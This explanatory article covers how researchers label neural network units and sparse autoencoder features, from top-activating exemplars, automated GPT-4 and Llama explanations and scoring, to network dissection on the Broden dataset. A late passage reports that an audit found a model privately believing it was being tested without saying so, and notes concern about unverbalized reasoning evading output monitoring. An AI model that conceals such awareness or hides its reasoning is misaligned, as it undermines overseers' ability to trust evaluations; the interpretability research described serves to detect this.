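# Labeling neural network units from top-activating examples and concept datasets

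## What it means to label a unit inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. Training adjusts the computation until the final output comes out right, without anyone deciding what the intermediate numbers should stand for. Yet some of these numbers rise when the input contains something recognizable, such as a dog or text in Arabic script. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, label such a number with a word, phrase or formula that describes what it responds to.

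### Units and their activations

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for any function of the network's input that yields a single number. The simplest unit is a neuron, which adds up the previous layer's outputs using learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. Image-processing networks often have convolutional channels, each of which applies one small learned filter at every position of the image and so yields a grid of numbers. A direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many neurons, is also a unit, as is a feature of a sparse autoencoder, explained below.

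A unit's value on a given input is its activation. A unit in a language model has one activation per token (a word or piece of a word), and a channel in an image model has one per image location. To study a unit, researchers run the network on a probe dataset, a collection of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and record the unit's activations as a list of numbers. To test a label, they compare this list with another of the same length that marks where the concept is present. The second list can come from human raters, an annotated dataset or another model.

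In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) labeled units in VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. Channel 150 of the 512 in its last convolutional layer responds most strongly to airplanes, although the training data had no label for airplanes.

A unit can be more or less active, but a concept is usually either present or absent, so most labeling procedures need a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Bau and colleagues set this threshold separately for each channel, so that the channel is active at 1% of all image positions. Other researchers count any activation above zero as active.

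### Why researchers moved from neurons to features

Many neurons are hard to give a single label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

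One explanation is superposition, the storage of more concepts than a layer has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training tiny networks to compress five properties of an input into two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five directions cannot all be at right angles in a plane, so the properties interfere slightly with one another. This causes little error as long as they rarely occur together, but a single neuron's activation then reflects several properties.

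Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated contexts. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts the right word there and splits its probability evenly among three words in the others, for an average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that fires in two contexts, even though nothing is in superposition.

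A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull the mixture apart. It is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If $x$ is the list of activations in the layer, the SAE computes

$$f_i(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; w_i \cdot (x - b) + b_i\bigr), \qquad x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds back. The weights $w_i$ and the offsets $b$ and $b_i$ are learned. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the total size of the $f_i$, and the second penalty keeps most of them at zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. The features come out of training without names. Researchers have to infer their meanings afterwards, usually from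 the text on which a feature is most active (Liu and Deng, 2026, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*), so labeling a feature is the same task as labeling a neuron.

It is disputed how much is gained by labeling SAE features instead of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that features are on average more interpretable than neurons, based on how well a language model can predict when a unit activates from its label alone (the auto-interpretability score). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) objects that recent work tracing computations through networks has left out the comparison with plain neurons, and recommends studying neurons as fully as possible before turning to other units. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) emphasize in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that a neuron is part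 of the model, whereas a feature is a learned approximation to what the model contains. When a feature doesn't activate on an input that its label covers, the label may be wrong, or the SAE may have learned a feature that activates on only some of the relevant inputs.

### What a label such as "dog detector" claims

Calling a unit a dog detector means that it is active when, and only when, a dog is present. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise for language models by treating a label as the set of strings it describes. The unit should activate on all the strings in the set and on no others. For example, the label "years between 2000 and 2003" fails if the unit does not activate on "2001" or if it activates on "pizza".

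This assumes that the label picks out a definite set, which many labels do not. For example, Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which GPT-4 wrote for a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL. It is unclear whether this label covers question marks. More than 30% of the labels in the same collection contain the words "related to", which makes them hard to refute.

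Real units almost never match a concept perfectly, so researchers measure how close they come. Let $A$ be the set of inputs (or tokens, or image positions) on which the unit is active, and $C$ the set on which the concept is present. Then

$$\text{label specificity} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{label sensitivity} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}.$$

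Label specificity is the share of the unit's activations on which the concept is present. Label sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit activates. Intersection over union (IoU) accounts for both kinds of error. Because $1/\text{IoU} = 1/\text{specificity} + 1/\text{sensitivity} - 1$, IoU can never exceed the lower of specificity and sensitivity.

One feature that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That 81% is the feature's specificity, and it is more than 600 times the specificity of a unit firing at random. The feature's sensitivity is less impressive, because in a random sample it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different feature was active in those five places.

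Gaps like these are easy to overlook, because a researcher who reads only the texts that activate a feature never sees the texts that should have activated it and did not. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests, which is much less useful for studying how the model handles such requests in general if it activates on only an arbitrary subset of them. They looked for gaps by having a language model write new texts that resemble a feature's activating examples, without using any label, and counting how many of the new texts activated the feature. They tested 1,347 features with high auto-interpretability scores, the usual measure of how well a feature is understood. Of these, 82 (about 6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

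A channel can have a very low IoU with a concept and still be good at detecting whether an image contains it, because IoU depends on how well the channel traces the concept's outline. Channel 150 of VGG-16 has an IoU of only 9.0% with airplanes, so either fewer than 17% of the image positions it marks show airplanes, or it marks fewer than 17% of the positions that do. Yet when Bau and colleagues used the channel's highest activation in each image to separate airplane photographs from others in a different dataset, it reached 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups).

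Papers use different names for these measures. Oikarinen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues call label specificity "recall" and label sensitivity "precision", because they treat the label as a predictor of the activation, with the activation as the ground truth. Some other papers treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names. "Specificity" also has a different meaning in medicine, where it is the share of healthy people who test negative.

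Oikarinen and colleagues use six images to show why one measure is not enough. A hypothetical unit is active on images of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Label specificity | Label sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% (2 of 3) | 100% (2 of 2) | 67% (2 of 3) |
| cat | 33% (1 of 3) | 100% (1 of 1) | 33% (1 of 3) |
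| pet | 100% (3 of 3) | 100% (3 of 3) | 100% (3 of 3) |
| animal | 100% (3 of 3) | 50% (3 of 6) | 50% (3 of 6) |

"Animal" gets perfect specificity although it is too broad, since every image that activates the unit shows an animal. Specificity alone therefore can't distinguish "animal" from "pet", and neither can a person who looks only at the images that activate the unit. Sensitivity has the opposite problem, giving perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" above every other label, but without the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, "pet" and "animal" would tie on all three measures.

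### Responding to a concept and being used for it

A unit could match the label "dog" perfectly and still have no effect on how the network processes dogs. Specificity, sensitivity and IoU measure only how the unit responds to inputs, so they can't show whether the unit affects the output. Bricken and colleagues treat a feature's effect on the output as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, because an SAE learns from activations alone and could pick up a pattern in the data that doesn't affect the model's behavior. They tested the Arabic-script feature by setting its activation to zero, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

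The standard test of whether a network uses a unit is to change the unit's activation and measure the effect on the output. Bau and colleagues removed the four channels in VGG-16 that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts, and the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. The four channels were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees. This is good evidence that the network uses some labeled units in the way their labels suggest. But the researchers chose the channels by how much damage their removal caused and looked at the labels afterwards, so the result is weaker evidence about what would happen if one picked a unit by its label and removed it.

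Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the information encoded by a multilingual language model's neurons overlapped with the information the model used, but was not the same. They ranked the neurons by how much each revealed about grammatical attributes such as tense and number, then altered the top-ranked ones. The neurons from which a classifier could best read an attribute were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions.

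Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses a neuron as its label suggests. For a neuron in GPT-2 XL labeled "years", they would run the model on "The year after 2000 is", copy the neuron's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They found no task in which altering a single neuron changed the answer in this way. They then altered groups of neurons. Groups chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random groups on most tasks, with some advantage for numbers. Groups chosen by measuring which neurons track the relevant words did far better. The labels may therefore be part of the problem, since measuring carefully what neurons respond to did help identify which ones the model uses.

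A unit can also respond to one concept and make the model more likely to write about another. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The label "business competition" fairly describes what activates this feature but is misleading about its effect on the output. They therefore use an input test, which checks whether a label predicts what activates the feature, and an output test, which checks whether the label matches the text the model writes when they increase the feature's activation. Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test than labels based on the words the feature makes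 more likely. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same two tests.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, one feature is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 out of 1 and its output score is close to zero. When this feature was forced to a high level, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The model appears to use the feature as information about what it has just read, so the feature would be the wrong choice for someone who wanted the model to write "primary".

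Arad and colleagues found high input scores mostly in early layers and high output scores mostly in late ones. Liu and Deng found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, by examining the weights through which each feature reads from the model and writes back to it. The pattern did not hold in Gemma 2, where they found that token-like features were common in both early and late layers and scarcer in the middle.

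### Two ways to arrive at a label

Researchers label units in two main ways. In the first, they collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and describe what those inputs have in common. Language models now often automate this procedure. Researchers must choose the probe dataset, how many examples to use, whether to include inputs that activate the unit less strongly, and which person or model writes the label. The second, network dissection, uses a dataset in which annotators or a segmentation model have marked where each concept appears. The unit is labeled with the concept whose marked regions overlap most with the regions where the unit is active. Researchers must choose the list of concepts, the activation threshold, and the minimum overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), below which the unit gets no label.

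## Labels from a unit's strongest examples

The exemplar procedure does not need a predefined list of concepts. Researchers record the unit's activations on the probe dataset and rank the inputs by the unit's highest or average activation on each. They then look for what the top few inputs, called exemplars, have in common and use that as the label.

At first, people labeled units by hand. Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, printed the nine strongest activations of selected channels next to the image patches that caused them, and described the patterns they saw. Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked crowd workers to look at a unit's top-ranked image regions, name their common theme and mark the regions that did not fit. OpenAI pointed out that inspecting neurons one by one is impractical in networks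 with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters (learned weights).

### GPT-4 as the reader

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts (one in 12,000) with the highest activations on a single token. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list, with one token and its activation on each line, and wrote a short label.

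To check the label, they used GPT-4 again as a simulator. This time it saw the label and some new excerpts (five to ten, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024)) and had to predict the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

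Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted one, and the bars denote averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. Scale does not affect the score, so a simulator that predicts half the right value everywhere still gets 1.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as the gold standard of the project. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how much the model's output changes:

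$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in output with predicted activations}}{\text{change in output with the neuron fixed at its average}}$$

The ablation score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than a constant. Ablation scoring took too much compute to run widely, so the team mostly relied on correlation, after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well and that people preferred labels with higher correlations. They reported scores on random excerpts and on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, where the labels score considerably higher.

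OpenAI acknowledged that most of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own label and revised the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Scores also rose when a more capable model wrote the labels but, as Atkinson and Feucht note, fell sharply as the model under study got larger.

The team then looked for directions that would be easier to label than neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, labeled it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions for that label, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions scored an average of 0.718 on top-and-random excerpts, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of this gain comes from the procedure optimizing the same score that it reports.

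The choice of five excerpts was empirical. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), Bills and colleagues found that showing more text hardly improved the scores and that including weaker activations lowered them.

The format of the exemplars given to the explainer can also matter. Lee and colleagues gave it the plain text of each excerpt followed by a list of the most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the mean score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers also rated labels without knowing which format had produced them, and the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, the formats did about equally well. So a weaker explainer can miss a pattern because of the layout, though even the best of these scores on random neurons is low.

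It is unclear how much the low scores reflect the neurons and how much they reflect the tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now attributes much of the problem to the tools and the older models. Cammarata recalls that the project found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative ranges, counted separately) have one main job. The two percentages come from different models and standards, and the newer one depends on which activations are considered too weak to count and on what counts as a single job.

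### Cheaper checks for millions of features

SAEs made the cost of scoring a bigger problem because a single dictionary can hold more than 100,000 features, and a model can have a dictionary for every layer. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) kept the overall structure of the 2023 pipeline but changed its components. They recorded each feature's activations on 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked in the text and their activation strengths listed afterwards. Writing the labels costs about $200 per million features.

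For scoring, they dropped the requirement that a model predict an activation for every token. An SAE feature is zero on almost all tokens, so predicting its activation mostly means predicting whether it is active. They therefore treated each label as a yes-or-no classifier and tested it in two main ways.

In detection, the scoring model reads whole excerpts and uses the label to predict which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, described an early version in 2024. For each feature, this version used 50 activating excerpts, five from each tenth of the range from weak to strong activations, and 20 random excerpts that did not activate the feature. EleutherAI shuffled the excerpts and showed them to the model five at a time.

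In fuzzing, every excerpt activates the feature and has some tokens marked. The scoring model must decide whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active. EleutherAI marked five excerpts correctly in each tenth of the range, and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens in two more. A label that names the right words but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so comparing the two scores can show what the label is missing.

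Paulo and colleagues compared these checks with simulation on cost and on agreement with human ratings of how well 81 labels fit the text. The costs are for scoring with Llama 70B on 100 excerpts per feature.

| Check | Task of the scoring model | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
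| Detection | Decide which excerpts activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |

These numbers make simulation hard to justify for large dictionaries, but fuzzing may be less reliable than its correlation with human ratings suggests. EleutherAI found that the scoring model was very bad at recognizing wrongly marked excerpts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) later measured how stable a feature's score is under changes that should not affect it. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. When they changed only the wording of the labels, the intraclass correlation for detection was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in another, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing.

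Detection scores were less robust to a new random draw of activating excerpts, with values of 0.18 and 0.07. The average over many features hardly changed, but the ten features that scored highest on one draw did not reliably overlap with the top ten on another. Detection scores are therefore much better evidence about a whole dictionary than about any one label in it.

A label that is too broad can also go undetected. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because the feature is inactive on most uses of "stop", but random excerpts seldom contain the word, so they rarely reveal the mistake.

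Researchers now use the same method to label other kinds of units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) applies it to features of attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. GPT-4o writes a label from the top eight contexts, and the label is tested on four more top contexts and four random ones.

### Why exemplars do not settle the label

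A unit's exemplars usually have several things in common, and the procedure offers no way to tell which of them the unit responds to. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit for cartons. If the cartons in the probe dataset often have cats sitting in them, the exemplars will fit "carton", "cat" and "cat in a carton" about equally well. Choosing between these labels requires an image of a carton without a cat or a cat without a carton, and the top few images may include neither.

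More exemplars help to some extent. If four in five carton photographs contained a cat, five exemplars drawn at random from them would all contain one about a third of the time, but thirty would do so only about once in 800 draws. The extra exemplars help only if whoever writes the label pays attention to the exceptions, and they may not. Bouanani and colleagues found an SAE feature whose strongest images nearly all show a spider in a web, but the fifth strongest shows a web with no spider. Existing methods labeled the feature "spider" or "garden spider" instead of "spider web", which was the better label because pictures of spiders do not activate the feature strongly.

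In text, the property that the examples share may also be in a part of the passage that the explainer doesn't use. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to mentions of the Titanic and also seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In many of those other cases, the next word was "boat". The labeling tool missed this pattern because it used only the text before the active token.

Sometimes a unit's strongest examples have no obvious common property. One of Cammarata's neurons detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each use is linked to the one before it, but no single property is common to all three. EleutherAI reports a different kind of case, in which a feature was active on various function words and punctuation marks. The explainer could not interpret these examples until it received the words that the feature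 makes more likely, which were "she", "her" and "herself".

### Adding similar inputs that do not activate the unit

A natural remedy for the carton problem is to also show the explainer cats that leave the unit inactive. Kalibhat and colleagues did this for image models in 2023 with a method called FALCON. It extracted labels separately from strongly activating images and from similar images with low activations, then deleted from the first list any that also appeared in the second. Bouanani and colleagues consider this brittle, since deleting a partly relevant concept can leave a worse label. Kalibhat and colleagues also found that only about 20% of neurons met their criteria for being explainable, so they moved on to groups of neurons.

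Contrastive Semantic Projection applies the idea to single units. It relies on CLIP, a model that turns both images and phrases into vectors of length one, in such a way that an image and a fitting phrase point in similar directions. For each exemplar $x^+$, the method finds the most similar image $x^-$ among those that activate the unit less than average. It then subtracts from the exemplar's vector the part that lies along its partner's:

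$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

Here $\phi$ is the CLIP vector, the angle brackets are the dot product, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the subtraction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The method sums the results over all pairs, giving more weight to stronger exemplars, and picks the candidate label whose vector has the largest dot product with the sum.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the exemplar's vector is $\alpha c + \beta f$, where $c$ stands for the carton and $f$ for the cat, and that the partner shows only the cat, so its vector is $f$. With $\gamma = 1$, the result is $\alpha\,(c - \langle c, f\rangle f)$. This removes the cat's contribution $\beta f$, but also any part of the carton's vector that pointed the same way as the cat's. Little of the carton's vector is lost if the two concepts are nearly unrelated, but if they are close, the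 subtraction can remove most of what the label should describe.

Contrastive images helped vision-language models propose labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed the models a grid of exemplars and a grid of contrastive images, and asked what was present in the first but not the second. For 200 SAE features with three labels each, this gave 529 different labels on average, compared with 390 from exemplars alone. The labels also predicted activations better for all but one of the models tested, by over 18% for the most improved model.

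To test the choice among candidate labels, the researchers generated images from each chosen label and measured how strongly the unit responded, as a percentage of its maximum on the probe dataset. Averaged over four sets of units and three lists of candidates, contrastive projection reached about 43%, CLIP-Dissect 41%, and SemanticLens, which contrastive projection extends, 38%. This measure is similar to label sensitivity, so it does not penalize a label for being too narrow. A different measure is the correlation between a unit's activations and how well the label fits real images. On the basic list of candidates, the method in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* scored 27.6% on this measure, against 24.2% for contrastive projection, probably because it is fitted to the whole range of activations.

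The risk in the simplified case also occurs in practice. For one feature that responds to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of what was animal-like, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it chose "African elephant". In a skin-cancer model, the exemplars and their contrastive images looked almost the same, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.96, and full subtraction scored 12.2%, compared with 18.3% for SemanticLens. Half-strength subtraction combined with labels proposed from contrastive images scored highest, at 25.3%. The approach seems well worth using, but $\gamma$ needs tuning for each domain, and a bad set of contrastive images can produce a label worse than the one it replaces.

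### What exemplars tell human readers

If exemplars convey what a unit responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict its activations on new images. Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this for image models. Participants who saw synthetic images optimized to strongly activate a channel were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with ordinary photographs that strongly activate the channel. This held for experts and lay people, and in most layers.

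That is good evidence that exemplars carry information about a unit. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) then tested something closer to what a label implies. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and judged which square changed the unit's activation more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' heads should pick the square that hides the head.

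People who had seen no exemplars got 60% right, presumably because hiding the main object is a sensible guess for many units. Photographs from the dataset raised this to between 66% and 67%, and synthetic images to 68%. Exemplars therefore closed roughly a sixth of the gap between 60% and a perfect score. People could recognize other images of the kind that activates a unit, but had only a modest idea of which part of the image was responsible. As in the carton example, someone who has only seen cats in cartons does not know whether to cover the cat or the carton.

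*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that neither larger models nor larger training datasets made units easier to predict from their strongly activating images. Participants used these images to predict which new image would activate a unit, giving more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine vision models. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, a network from 2014.

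### Models trained on exemplar labels

Researchers have also used exemplar labels as training data. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label SAE features without seeing any exemplars. They inserted a feature's direction into the explainer model as if it were a word, asked what the feature responds to, and trained the model to answer with the feature's label on Neuronpedia, a public website of automatically labeled features. Another language model graded the answers for features held out from training by their similarity to the Neuronpedia labels, and the best explainers averaged about 77 out of 100.

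Li and colleagues then read 100 answers that had been graded zero. They traced 43.5% of these to poor original labels, which described the exemplars only partly or not at all. Another 11% were mistakes by the grader, and 18% involved features that activate too rarely to characterize. Only about 27% were plain errors by the explainer. In one case of a poor label, the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but the Neuronpedia label was about technical and computational terms. The explainer had answered that the feature marked comparisons or contrasts.

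The 43.5% is a share of the worst-graded answers, so it does not mean that nearly half of all Neuronpedia labels are poor. But it does make similarity to existing labels an unreliable way to judge a system that may write better ones. When Li and colleagues scored labels by how well they predict activations, the trained explainer got 45.1 and the original labels 43.3. A model can outdo its training labels if their errors are mostly random, because it learns what the labels have in common and the errors tend to cancel out. Mistakes that recur across many labels, such as naming the cat whenever there is a carton, would not cancel out. The activation test might not reveal them either, because its simulator also learned from Neuronpedia labels.

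Training without labels is one way to avoid inheriting these errors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of a layer's activations at one point in a text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so no one has to collect exemplars or decide what they share. The description applies to what the layer holds at that point, whereas a unit label is supposed to apply wherever the unit is active.

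The training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They used the tool when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested without saying so.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly to break networks down into interpretable components and explain how they interact, now favors work likely to help AI safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. That makes it more urgent to develop methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

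## Labels from overlap with a concept dataset: network dissection

Network dissection starts from a list of annotated concepts instead of a unit's exemplars. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Network Dissection* to compare whole networks. They wanted to count how many human concepts the units in a layer match without asking people to inspect each unit.

### A dataset with the concepts already marked

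Their probe dataset, Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), combines five existing collections of annotated images and adds color labels.

| Category | Concepts | Source of the annotations | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | ADE | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Object parts | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
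| Textures | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colors | 11 | Assigned automatically | 59,250 |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, gives the total as 1,197 concepts. The counts in the table add up to 1,376, presumably because some concepts belong to more than one category.

Most annotations mark a concept pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. The researchers merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

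### From activation maps to a label

The procedure has six steps for each convolutional channel $k$:

1. Run the network on every Broden image $x$ and record the channel's activation map, which is its grid of activations.
2. Set the activation threshold $T_k$ so that the channel exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions in all images. (The 2020 study of VGG-16 used 1%.)
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations, filling in the new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest original values.
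4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These pixels form the mask $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare this mask with the annotated region $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

6. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU, and count the channel as a detector of that concept only if the IoU is above 0.04.

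The sums include only images that have at least one annotation in the same category as $c$. Otherwise, a photograph from the texture collection may show a dog that nobody marked, and the channel's response to that dog would wrongly count as an error.

As a small example, suppose the probe dataset has three images of 16 pixels each. Below, B marks pixels annotated as dog where the channel is active, U marks pixels where the channel is active but no dog is annotated, and D marks pixels annotated as dog where the channel is inactive. Image 3 comes from the texture collection and has no object annotations.

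```
Image 1      Image 2      Image 3
. . . .      . . . .      U . . .
. B B D      . . U .      U . . .
. B D D      . . U .      U . . .
. U . .      . . . .      . . . .
```

In image 1, the intersection is 3 pixels and the union is 7. Image 2 has annotated objects but no dog, so it adds nothing to the intersection and 2 pixels to the union. Image 3 doesn't count, so the IoU for "dog" is 3/(7 + 2), or 33%. If image 3 did count, the IoU would be 3/12, or 25%.

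Every pixel has a color, so the score for "black" uses all three images. Suppose black covers 6 pixels and the channel is active on 4 of them. The channel is active on 9 pixels across the three images, so the IoU for "black" is 4/(9 + 6 − 4), or 36%. The channel gets the label "black", although "dog" scored nearly as well. The two scores come from different sets of images, so a small difference between categories is weak evidence for one label over the other.

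Bau and colleagues don't explain why they chose a cut-off of 0.04, but they report that other values change the number of detectors without changing how the networks rank. This cut-off is lenient for a single label, because at an IoU of 0.04, label specificity and label sensitivity can't both be above 7.7%.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that even the best example units in the 2017 paper have an IoU of only about 30%. But a low IoU alone doesn't show that a label is wrong, since the airplane channel in VGG-16 separated airplane photographs from others quite well with an IoU of 9%. Freiesleben also points out that as many as 37 units in one ResNet match the concept "airplane". These labels could all be correct, because Zhou and colleagues found that detectors for the same kind of object respond to different appearances of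 it. In that case, though, the label "airplane" is too coarse to describe what each of the 37 units detects.

### The check against human labels

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognize scenes in a dataset called Places205. They compared the labels with phrases that three people had written for each unit in the 2015 study of object detectors. Zhou and colleagues explain that the comparison used the most common description, or the one its writer was most confident about if the three disagreed.

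Raters first judged whether each human description was valid, and units with valid descriptions counted as interpretable. For each of these units, raters then saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given word or phrase described most of those regions. The human and automatic labels came in random order, and raters did not know which were which.

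| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units people could interpret | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human labels accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
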